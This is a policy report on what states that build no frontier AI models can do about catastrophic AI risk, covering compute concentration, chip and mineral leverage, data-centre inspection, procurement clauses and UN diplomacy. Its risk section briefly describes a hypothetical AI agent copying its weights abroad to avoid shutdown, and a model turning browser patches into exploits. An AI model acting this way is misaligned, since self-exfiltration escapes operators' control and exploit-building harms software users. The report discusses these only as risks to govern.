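# States without frontier AI in the governance of catastrophic AI risk

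## Which states lack frontier AI, and what they are being asked to help govern

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of them, while people in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes very large and possibly irreversible harm. Roughly 190 states face that risk but build none of the models that create it. The governance question is what those states can and should do to reduce it, and what they may fairly ask for in return.

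### Frontier models and how they could cause a catastrophe

A frontier model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by processing vast amounts of text and other data on specialised chips. The industry calls these chips and the data centres that house them "compute". One such chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. A developer needs huge numbers of them, first to train a model and then to run it for customers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by what models can do, so there is no fixed size threshold, and a model that was at the frontier last year may be ordinary now.

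Most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the weights, and no government can recall the copies. Users can adapt the model to their own needs, but they can also strip out its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

Writers on catastrophic risk usually distinguish misuse, accident and loss of control. There is already a small-scale example of misuse. Software makers often publish a repair to their code some time before the update reaches users. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running collection of its research, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Holes in one browser are not catastrophic, but the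 worry is that hostile people will use the same skill to attack the software of hospitals, banks and power stations.

An accident can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, an AI system balancing a region's electricity supply might misread a faulty sensor and disconnect power lines that are in use, causing telephone networks and then payment systems to fail. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) warn of such cascades between energy, transport, finance and communications. Loss of control means that an AI system follows a course of action its operators cannot stop. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, might copy its weights to rented servers abroad to avoid being shut down, and it might then be impossible to find every copy.

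The evidence for these routes is uneven. Qiao and colleagues judge that criminal misuse and failures in critical systems have already done damage, while the conditions that could trigger a loss of control "remain insufficiently understood". They still want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release because the harm might be irreversible.

### How concentrated frontier development is

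Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable models released in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. A later South Korean government count, cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), raises the first three figures to 59, 35 and 8. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for technical advance, historical significance or citations, and many were never close to the frontier. Training compute is a better guide to who builds the largest systems, and it is even more concentrated. The writer Dror Poleg found in August 2026, using Epoch's database, that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

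The chips are concentrated in much the same places. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to trace them and estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Ownership is even more concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Of the more than 60 very large AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026, only three were in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Germany, Japan and France once led in scientific supercomputing, but by May 2025 they had only marginal roles in AI clusters, according to Epoch AI.

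Figures like these leave only one state with frontier AI if the frontier means the single best model. China is close enough behind that it makes more sense to treat the frontier as a band a few months deep, which includes China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and counts back to the day when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

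Other measures give wider gaps. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, puts the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from an earlier six to ten. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The public figure may understate the lag, because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. All of these gaps may also be wider once unreleased models are counted, since laboratories can reach a score well before they release anything. Even so, the lag is short compared with the time diplomacy takes. A dangerous capability that only an American company has in January may be available for anyone to download before the end of the year. Running the largest open-weight models still takes powerful hardware, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small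 enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within about a year.

### What counts as a state without frontier AI

A state without frontier AI is one that hosts no developer of frontier models and cannot by its own law compel one to change or stop its work. The power to compel is the part that bears on risk. In June 2026 the US government used this power in a way that no government in Europe, Africa or Latin America could have. It issued an export-control directive that required Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its systems. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both systems for all users until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings recounts.

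In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish where a company has its headquarters from where the work happens, and they stress that neither connection on its own establishes government control. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the supply-chain positions they record, while one position is located in Switzerland. Companies headquartered in Vietnam hold one, while four are located in Vietnam.

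The United Kingdom is the hardest state to classify. Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company, and Stanford HAI counts its research under Google. Britain has some frontier AI if "developer" means the laboratory, but none if it means the company that decides what to train and release. The second definition is more useful here because, if Parliament banned frontier work on British soil, Google could continue it in California with the same models and data centres. By that definition, Britain is a state without frontier AI, though it has unusual expertise and access.

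Taiwan and the Netherlands lack frontier AI, but they have some power over it because they control supplies that developers need, though not the developers themselves. (Taiwan is not a UN member and most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it makes its own industrial law.) The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If either stopped deliveries, it would disrupt the next generation of chips, but existing models would keep running.

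The United Arab Emirates has large data centres full of chips that American companies design and the US government licenses for export. The Emirati authorities could stop a training run by switching off the site, but the developer could resume it elsewhere. So the UAE also meets the definition of a state without frontier AI.

France and India fail the test for another reason. Each can regulate a national developer, but that developer is not at the frontier. The French company Mistral still builds models, though Brookings describes it as small and increasingly reliant on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft for finance and customers. India's Sarvam released models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in March 2026, and *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists them among that season's open-weight releases. The largest models whose size is public have around a trillion parameters,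 though size is only a rough guide to ability. Either country could move up, and would leave the category if its company reached the frontier. South Korea is perhaps the most likely country to reach the frontier next, although Brookings does not rank its models with the best American and Chinese ones.

Barbados clearly fits the definition of a state without frontier AI. It has no frontier developer, no large AI data centre, no critical supplier and fewer than 300,000 people. It is also a useful example because its computers run the same browsers as computers in the United States.

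The European Union can compel American AI developers by law only up to a point. It regulates general-purpose models, and Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American companies behave. But a developer that dislikes the rules can withdraw from Europe and go on training. The EU sets conditions for entering its market, which may be burdensome, whereas the US government can reach the developer wherever it sells.

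### Four groups of states

States without frontier AI differ so much that general claims about them are usually wrong. Dividing them into four groups captures most of the differences that matter for risk.

| Group | What puts a state in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers to the AI industry | Its companies or territory provide chips, machinery, materials or components | Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea |
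| Hosts of compute | Large AI data centres stand on its territory | United Arab Emirates, Malaysia |
| Large markets | Developers would give something up to keep its customers | EU members acting together, India, Brazil |
| Small or low-income states | It has little of any of these | Barbados, Malawi |

The groups overlap. Japan is both a supplier and a market, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo is a poor country that mines cobalt for the electronics industry. Governments may also misjudge their own place in the supply chain. Liu and Turobov divide the chain into 137 elements and find that a third appear in none of the 117 policy documents they reviewed.

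Moving from the last group into the second is hard, even for a country with cheap electricity. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in compute across 85 countries. Hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at a world price, so production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20 percent, and modest doubts about regulation, finance or trust can wipe out the advantage of cheap electricity. Spare power alone will not make most poor countries important hosts.

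Two familiar labels only partly match these groups. The global south is the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, which form a group in UN diplomacy. A middle power is a state other than the United States or China with real economic or diplomatic influence. India fits both labels and lacks frontier AI. Germany is a middle power but not part of the global south, and Barbados is the reverse. China has frontier AI and often aligns itself with the global south.

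The literature on each label focuses on a different grievance. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) defines the related term "Global Majority" by region and history of marginalisation, and discusses exclusion from research, infrastructure and rule-making. Brookings writes about rich industrial countries that fear dependence on American or Chinese systems. A proposal that satisfied one of those countries, such as South Korea, might therefore offer nothing to Malawi.

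### Who has had a seat, and what the others are asked to do

The best-known measure of exclusion comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body took seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN and counted the states that had endorsed each:

- the OECD and G20 principles of 2019
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention
- a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI
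- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits of 2023 and 2024

Seven states were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were party to none: 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of 23 in Eastern Europe. All 29 states in the Western group were party to at least one.

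The figure of seven is partly an artefact, because one of the initiatives was the G7's own and no state outside the G7 could have been included in all of them. Six of the seven fully included states lack frontier AI, which suggests that wealth and alliances mattered more for inclusion than AI capability did. The figure of 118 is more reliable, but it dates from September 2024 and leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. UN processes have since widened, and all 193 member states had a place at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

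The requests now reaching these states are mostly practical. Qiao and colleagues want countries to coordinate safety tests, check whether developers keep their commitments, report incidents across borders and help one another build the skills to do so. Many states are poorly equipped for this work. When Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries, they found that most had institutions in place but were weaker at technical evaluation and verification. Chatham House, the London research institute, argues that enforceable agreements are out of reach for now because the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty and China cannot accept outside inspection of confidential model weights. Other states may therefore end up building testing and reporting arrangements for an agreement that does not yet exist.

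Help from the Netherlands could well make a catastrophe less likely while help from Barbados does not. Whether a state's help would reduce the danger is a separate question from what states without frontier AI should do and what others should give them, which depends on fairness and authority. Barbados may be owed a say despite having almost no influence on the danger, because its people would suffer the harm, while the Netherlands may need no payment for using its considerable influence. The ozone and climate treaties had to deal with both questions at once, and people debating AI often treat an argument about one as an argument about the other.

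## Whether states without frontier AI can change the level of risk

Whether the Netherlands, Malaysia or Barbados can make a catastrophe less likely depends partly on how countries' efforts combine. For some tasks every country's effort helps a little, for others one country can do the whole job, and for others one careless country can undo everyone else's work.

### How countries' efforts combine

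A public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can keep others from enjoying. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) count a stable climate and disease eradication as global public goods and ask whether AI safety is one too. They think markets may supply too little of it, because a company pays for its own precautions while most of the benefit goes to other people. Governments have the same reason to let others pay, which economists call free riding.

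How tempting free riding is depends on how the contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules. Write x₁, x₂, … xₙ for what each of n countries contributes, and X for the amount of the good that all of them end up with:

- Sum of efforts: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Single best effort: X = max(x₁, x₂, … xₙ)
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ)

The economists Todd Sandler and Scott Barrett later applied these rules to relations between states. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a Resources commentary written just after the 2007 Bali climate talks, gives an example of each. Climate change depends on the sum of all countries' emissions. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one rich country could pay to deflect it and would gain by doing so even if nobody else helped. Smallpox eradication depended on the weakest link. The last case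 of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts, the disease would still exist.

Hirshleifer found that, compared with a rule that sums contributions, free riding does less damage under the weakest-link rule and more under the single-best-effort rule. A country that slackens in a weakest-link task leaves less of the good for everyone, including itself. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play all three games and got the pattern the theory predicts. This is encouraging, but it assumes that every country wants the good and can supply its share. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and the world probably could not eradicate smallpox today, according to the Resources commentary.

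AI governance includes tasks of all three kinds.

| Task | How efforts combine | Who settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ways to make powerful systems safe | Single best effort, if the finder shares the method | A leading laboratory or institute |
| Restraint at the frontier | Weakest link among a few | The frontier developers and the governments over them |
| Stopping dangerous systems from spreading or relocating | Weakest link among many | Every country that could host one |
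| Paying for shared research and testing | Sum of efforts | Mostly the richer states |
| Resilience to attacks and failures | Mostly national | Each state for itself |

Restraint here means not training or releasing a model that nobody can control. Every developer has to exercise it, because one careful developer does not protect anyone from a careless one. Restraint is therefore not a single best effort, even though few companies are involved. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* covers mutual restraint in its own chapter, separately from the goods that states must supply. Sharing safety methods is also harder than sharing a vaccine. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work makes systems more capable, so a laboratory that publishes it may also help less careful rivals.

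### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that three frontier developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that twenty countries that later host similar systems each have a 1% chance. If these chances are all independent, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.95³ × 0.99²⁰, or about 70.1%, so the total risk is about 29.9%. The right-hand column of the table shows the same calculation with hosts that carry almost no risk.

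| What happens | Total risk, hosts at 1% each | Total risk, hosts at 0.01% each |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 29.9% | 14.4% |
| Developers halve their risk | 24.2% | 7.5% |
| Hosts halve their risk | 22.4% | 14.3% |
| Both halve their risk | 16.2% | 7.4% |

If hosts carry 1% each, leaving them out of an agreement is a serious mistake. Halving the developers' risk alone lowers the total from 29.9% to 24.2%, and halving the hosts' risk as well lowers it to 16.2%. The hosts matter because there are twenty of them. A single host that halves its own risk lowers the total only to 29.5%, while a single developer that does so lowers it to 28.0%. If the hosts' risk is negligible, as in the right-hand column, an agreement among the developers alone would achieve nearly all of the possible reduction.

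Timing can have the same effect. By the time the hosts have dangerous systems, the developers may already have caused a catastrophe or built defences that make the later systems harmless. In either case, the risk is 14.3%, or 7.3% if the developers halve their risk, whatever the hosts do. A lag of three to ten months between closed and open-weight models does not leave much time to build such defences, so it would be rash to assume that the hosts will always be too late to affect the risk.

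The chances may not be independent either. Suppose all twenty hosts run copies of one open-weight model, and a hidden flaw in it will cause a catastrophe either everywhere or nowhere. Their 1% chance then counts only once, and the total risk is 15.1%. In that case, the developer is best placed to remove the risk, before release.

The example also leaves out relocation. Suppose the United States bans a project and the developer looks for the country with the loosest rules. If nineteen of the twenty hosts refuse the project and one accepts, it goes ahead and the nineteen refusals achieve nothing, which is the pure weakest-link case. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a formula for intermediate cases that ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives the smallest the most weight. Relocating a frontier project is probably an intermediate case.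 Few countries have the electricity and chips for it, and moving is expensive, so each refusal makes the project somewhat harder. Running a smaller open-weight model is much closer to the pure case, because almost any country could host it.

### Chip-making equipment and components

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have more control over the hardware needed for frontier AI than any other states outside the United States and China. Chatham House says that ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines gives the Netherlands "a geopolitical bargaining chip". The Dutch government could refuse export licences for new machines. It could also forbid ASML's engineers to service the machines already in customers' factories, which would probably reduce chip production sooner. South Korea could withhold the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, since two Korean companies make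 most of it.

Such a cut-off would take several years to have its full effect, because developers would keep the chips they have. It would also harm hospitals and defenders of computer networks, who need new chips too. A supplier could instead deliver on condition that the final user accepts safety inspections. But ASML sells to chipmakers, so a manufacturer such as TSMC and then a designer such as Nvidia would have to pass the condition on before it reached a frontier developer.

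A state that used this leverage would do itself enormous harm. Anton Leicht accepts in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the leverage is real but calls using it "economically suicidal". ASML would lose revenue, and its customers would have a reason to fund a rival. The United States could retaliate directly, because a factory in San Diego makes the light source for ASML's most advanced machines. Taiwan would be defying the United States, which it relies on for weapons to defend itself against China.

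A government acting only for its own people will use such a lever when

b × Δp > c

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, b is what a catastrophe would cost that country, and c is what using the lever would cost it. The Netherlands has about 18 million of the world's 8 billion people. Counted in lives, it would get roughly 0.2% of the benefit of a safer world and carry much of the cost. So a lever can be worth using for the world as a whole and still not be worth using for the state that holds it, unless others share the cost.

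### Siting and inspecting data centres

The government of a country that hosts large data centres can see information that the developer's customers cannot, such as how much power a site draws and who rents it. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, propose that governments in the global south use this information. Operators would report large training runs and check who their customers are. Inspectors would make random visits, and a company that hid a run would face a heavy penalty. A government that owns the computer, as India owns its AIRAWAT machine, could require developers to pause a run if the model shows dangerous abilities.

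Abungu and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 only 325 to 1,400 of the world's tens of thousands of data centres were large enough to hold an AI supercomputer, which is few enough to inspect. They concede that American regulation remains the main way to control American companies, and they want host governments to cooperate with whatever American or international body checks compliance.

A host with strict rules may lose investment to a more lenient one. Lokshin's cost model suggests that the loss could be severe, because a burdensome inspection regime might cancel out a host's whole advantage. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand would not lose business to one another if they adopted the same rules at the same time. The United Arab Emirates has a further difficulty, because the American government licenses its chips. The Emirates can inspect on its own authority, but a dispute over inspections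 would put its next chip shipment at risk.

Inspection is much less effective for a model that fits on a few rented machines. An inspector at a data centre can count the chips, but cannot easily tell whether a customer is adapting an open-weight model for a bank or removing its safeguards. Reporting rules for cloud companies might catch some of those removing safeguards, but would miss anyone who buys their own hardware.

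### Critical minerals

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI infrastructure to cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister tied Africa's role in setting AI rules to its minerals and to processing more of them on the continent (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Both governments were asking for a larger share of the industry, and neither threatened to withhold minerals until developers became safer.

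The Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and has shown that it can restrict supply. In 2025 it suspended exports and then replaced the ban with quotas, which pushed up the price. But most cobalt goes into batteries, and chips need so little of it that chipmakers could outbid almost anyone. Chinese refineries process most of what the Congo exports. A new ban would therefore hurt Chinese refiners and battery makers long before it delayed AI training in the United States.

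If the Congo imposed a ban, it would immediately lose export revenue and mining jobs. Buyers would look for other suppliers and for batteries without cobalt. Minerals therefore give states little power to reduce catastrophic risk. They are more useful in bargaining over factories, investment and a place in negotiations.

### Market access and procurement

Governments can also set conditions for selling AI in their countries, either by law, as the European Union does, or as customers. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit on AI safety, which Barbados and the UN held on 23 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept safety principles before entering a market. Such a condition can change how a developer works, since keeping a separate model for one market is expensive. The condition fails if the developer values the market less than the freedom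 it would give up.

The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, made a different demand at the same summit. When an interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she wanted this to be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

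Mottley's right to cut off a purchased model could work through an ordinary contract. The seller would promise to stop the service when the government gives notice, and the government would keep control of the accounts and connections its ministries use to reach the model. This would help if a model running the ports or the tax office began to misbehave. It would not help much against an agent that attacks from abroad, because the attacker would not be using the Barbadian government's account. The contract also could not recall an open-weight model.

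The clause would place little burden on Barbados until the government used it. If the customs service no longer had staff who could clear cargo without the model, switching it off would close the port, so the right is useful only if the government keeps a working backup. A seller might also refuse the clause, since losing so small a customer would hardly affect it. Chatham House recommends that middle powers harmonise their procurement rules so they can bargain together. Caribbean governments could do the same by writing an identical clause into all their contracts. The United States already has a much stronger power to switch models off, as its June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed.

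### Talent

India, Britain, France and Canada train many of the researchers who work in American laboratories. A government can hire some of them for a public institute that tests models, as Britain has done. Most of the cost is salaries, and companies can offer much higher ones. Few of these governments could order their citizens home, and the departure of a few dozen people would barely slow a large company.

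The ownership of laboratories matters as well as people. Chatham House calls Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 "a cautionary tale" for Britain and recommends that governments be able to block such sales. Blocking a sale keeps the laboratory under national law, but may also cut it off from the money and compute it needs to stay at the frontier.

Abungu and colleagues add a less obvious group, the people who rate a model's answers during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the best of several answers and the developer trains the model to produce more like it. Countries where many raters live could attach safety conditions to the work. Abungu and colleagues foresaw that feedback from other AI systems might replace human raters, and developers have since automated much of this work. Withholding raters could also make models less safe, because their choices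 help teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

### Votes and courts

Small island states have had almost no economic leverage over large greenhouse gas emitters, so their climate record is the best available test of what states can achieve through votes and legal argument.

At the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, the large emitters settled on a goal of keeping global warming below 2°C. The Alliance of Small Island States wanted 1.5°C, because its lowest-lying members might not survive 2°C. It won a promise that governments would review the goal by 2015, and the experts who reviewed it found that even 2°C would bring high risks in some regions. At the Paris summit that year, Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, helped assemble a coalition that the European Union and eventually the United States joined. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to hold warming well below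 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

The new goal changed both climate research and national targets. The Paris conference asked the UN's climate science panel for a report on 1.5°C of warming, and in 2018 the panel found that meeting the goal required net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. Many governments then set net-zero targets for mid-century. But the Paris Agreement let each country write its own pledge and set no emissions quotas. Global emissions kept rising, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. The islands also accepted a decision that the agreement's article on climate damage could not be a basis for liability or compensation.

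Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 330,000 people, led the effort to have the UN General Assembly request an opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. A state can normally bring another before the court only if both have accepted its authority. The Assembly can request an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned, and no country can veto the request. A group of law students in the region began campaigning for the opinion in 2019. Vanuatu's government took up the idea in 2021 and gathered supporting states from several continents. In March 2023 more than 130 governments co-sponsored Vanuatu's resolution, which the Assembly adopted without a vote.

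In July 2025 the judges unanimously held that states have legal duties to protect the climate under both the climate treaties and customary law, which binds even states that have left those treaties. They treated 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, so the islands' earlier diplomacy strengthened Vanuatu's case. They also said that a state must regulate private companies with due diligence, and that a breach can require it to pay reparation if there is a close enough causal link to the damage. The opinion is not binding, found no particular state in breach, awarded no money and did not directly cut emissions, but it gave lawyers in other cases an authoritative statement of the law.

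States without frontier AI could ask the court a similar question about a government whose companies build dangerous models. They could draw on the duty to prevent serious harm across borders, which is older than climate law, and on what the judges said about private companies. The case would be harder to make because the judges in the climate case had decades of agreed science to rely on, and nothing comparable exists yet for loss of control over AI. The climate opinion also took about six years from the students' first campaign, and several generations of AI models can be released and replaced in that time. The states bringing the question would need lawyers and diplomats' time, and they would risk annoying a government that gives them aid.

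Coalitions can sometimes also change binding rules. Abungu and colleagues describe how, in 2001, African and other developing countries won a declaration at the World Trade Organization confirming that governments could license the production of patented medicines without the patent holder's consent. These countries had leverage because the organisation decides by consensus and its richer members wanted a new round of trade talks. No comparable bargain on AI currently depends on their agreement. The same influence could also increase the risk. Abungu and colleagues warn that if governments come to see highly capable AI as essential for development, they may vote for weaker rules and offer developers an easier place to work.

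### Whether the influence is real

Abungu and colleagues argue that India, Singapore and some coalitions could be fairly important in preventing an AI catastrophe. Leicht argues that middle powers have almost no usable influence over frontier development and do harm by seeking it. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Abungu and colleagues focus largely on what might happen inside the countries they discuss, while Leicht focuses on what middle powers can do to the United States and China.

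Abungu and colleagues assume that someone could build a dangerous system in the global south. Their evidence that India could train one is weak by the standards of 2026. They cite AIRAWAT, a supercomputer that ranked only 75th in the world in 2023, and plans by Amazon and Microsoft for data centres in India with more than a gigawatt of capacity each over ten years. Those data centres would be large enough to matter, but their American owners would decide what runs there.

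Their evidence on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model to change its behaviour, has held up better. They described a technique that cut the memory needed to fine-tune a model of 65 billion parameters from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, so that one processor was enough. They also noted that Singapore ranked third in a 2023 index of national AI capacity, and that India ranked second for talent. They want developers who fine-tune the most advanced open-weight models to assess the risks, report problems to the government, and get its approval before releasing anything that looks severely dangerous. They admit that this needs a competent and well-funded regulator. These rules would reach companies in Bengaluru, but not criminals who fine-tune a model on one processor without registering.

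Leicht thinks dangerous abilities will inevitably spread, and he wants middle powers to prepare for it. But he disputes that outsiders can shape what American and Chinese developers build. His main example is the EU's AI Act. The EU has delayed enforcement several times, and he expects that a developer facing a seriously burdensome rule would get the US government to intervene. He thinks regulating foreign companies through market access worked best when few politicians were paying attention, as with Europe's data protection law, and that AI is now far too prominent for that. He thinks UN appeals for limits on AI are even less likely to work, because no American government would let other countries decide the matter.

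The European market's effect on large American companies, which Brookings accepts, supports the view that outside states can change the level of risk. The evidence fits both views if a government's influence depends on how much it demands. Developers have put up with European requirements to document and disclose, but no outside government has yet made a developer abandon a model it wanted to train. Leicht published his essay in January 2026, and the American directive that June supported him on one point, because it showed that the power to take a frontier system offline lies with the American government.

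Leicht also claims that pursuing leverage is self-defeating. He says American opponents of AI safety already describe it as a European import, and open talk of constraining the United States from abroad makes that charge easier to believe. In middle powers, he argues, when safety advocates ask their government to use scarce influence for the benefit of the whole world, it stops listening to them on other issues. Two campaign groups, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed that middle powers threaten critical digital infrastructure, and Leicht says the groups are honest about what coercion would take. But he argues that every country that joined would gain by defecting, and he sees no way for the countries to back down once they had begun.

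This part of the case rests on Leicht's reading of the political mood, for which he offers no measurements. The argument also applies more to campaigners than to governments. When Mottley demanded a right to cut off a model, she was seeking protection for Barbados rather than asking it to make a sacrifice for the world, and a demand like that does little harm to her credibility with her own voters.

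Leicht argues that middle powers should work on resilience instead. He warns that criminals may use AI against rich, poorly defended populations early, and that a government that cannot regulate the models will have to pay for defences. Small states can do much of this too. Barbados, for example, can patch its hospitals' software without anyone else's permission. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) finds that most decision-makers lack the data, tools and networks to prepare for the next crisis, and identifies two options, aligning with a great power or coordinating with one another. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Resilience would make an attempted attack less likely to become a catastrophe, but it would offer much less protection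 against a developer in California losing control of its own system.

Oladimeji, replying from Nigeria in a forum discussion called *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, argues that middle powers need not choose between national interest and global safety. He says an official who understands how AI can fail or be misused will protect Nigerians better and also have something useful to say in international negotiations. He agrees that middle powers probably cannot stop the race. Leicht would answer that money and skilled people are limited, so work on treaties takes time away from defence. That may be true of a small campaign group, but a foreign ministry and a cybersecurity agency usually have separate staff.

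A plan published by Forethought, a research organisation, follows Leicht's advice to build up national strength, but for a different purpose. Middle powers would keep as much economic and military leverage as they could while AI advances, starting with access to frontier models on the same terms as American companies. They would then use it to insist that any superintelligent system refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. Leicht himself allows that stronger middle powers might one day affect frontier development again. The plan would work only if the leverage lasted until the system existed and outsiders could check what a finished model will refuse to do, which nobody can yet do reliably even with full access.

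## How global-south governments have responded to warnings of catastrophe

A government will use its influence over AI to reduce catastrophic risk only if its ministers take that risk seriously, and ministers in the global south disagree about how seriously to take it. Their disagreement was clear in late September 2026, when the UN General Assembly held its annual debate and the Security Council met to discuss AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both briefed the Council, had already called for slower AI development, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). President Trump dismissed the fears as a "hoax".

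The table sorts eleven governments by what their leaders said or signed that month. It also shows which signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, the first intergovernmental statement on the dangers of frontier AI, and which were among the first to sign the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026.

| Government | Response | Main demand | Bletchley, 2023 | Call for Control, at launch |
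|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Endorses control | Testing and common standards | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | Endorses control | The same, with an African stake in the rules | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Endorses control | Safeguards alongside investment in skills | Yes | Yes |
| Türkiye | Endorses control | A UN convention on AI | Yes | Yes |
| Pakistan | Conditional support | Pacing without gatekeeping | No | No |
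| Barbados | Conditional support | Rules that every state can help shape | No | No |
| India | Development first | Each nation's right to its own models | Yes | No |
| Bangladesh | Development first | Technology transfer and affordable access | No | No |
| DR Congo | Development first | Skills, funding and a part in setting norms | No | No |
| Nigeria | Rejects a risk-first approach | Investment and partnership | Yes | No |
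| Argentina | Rejects a risk-first approach | No regulation in advance | No | No |

### Endorsing control of frontier AI

The clearest endorsement is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Norway and Finland launched on 21 September. The leaders who signed it want companies to test models before deployment and give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. They did not ask anyone to slow down, nor did they propose a limit on what a company may train. They described testing as mandatory, but only a government with power over the developer can require it, and neither the United States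 nor China signed at launch.

The text has 22 signatories, who represent the European Commission and 20 states without frontier AI. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, incorrectly counts the signatories as 22 countries. Five of the 20 states belong to the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan and Türkiye, which are outside the bloc, also signed. No government in South Asia, Latin America or the Caribbean did.

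Some signatories wanted more than the Call offers. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye told the General Assembly that a common legal framework was "long overdue" and called for a UN convention, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. South Africa's president signed the Call, and three days later his foreign minister asked for an African role in writing the rules. A government can therefore support strict control while objecting to who designs it.

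### Conditional support

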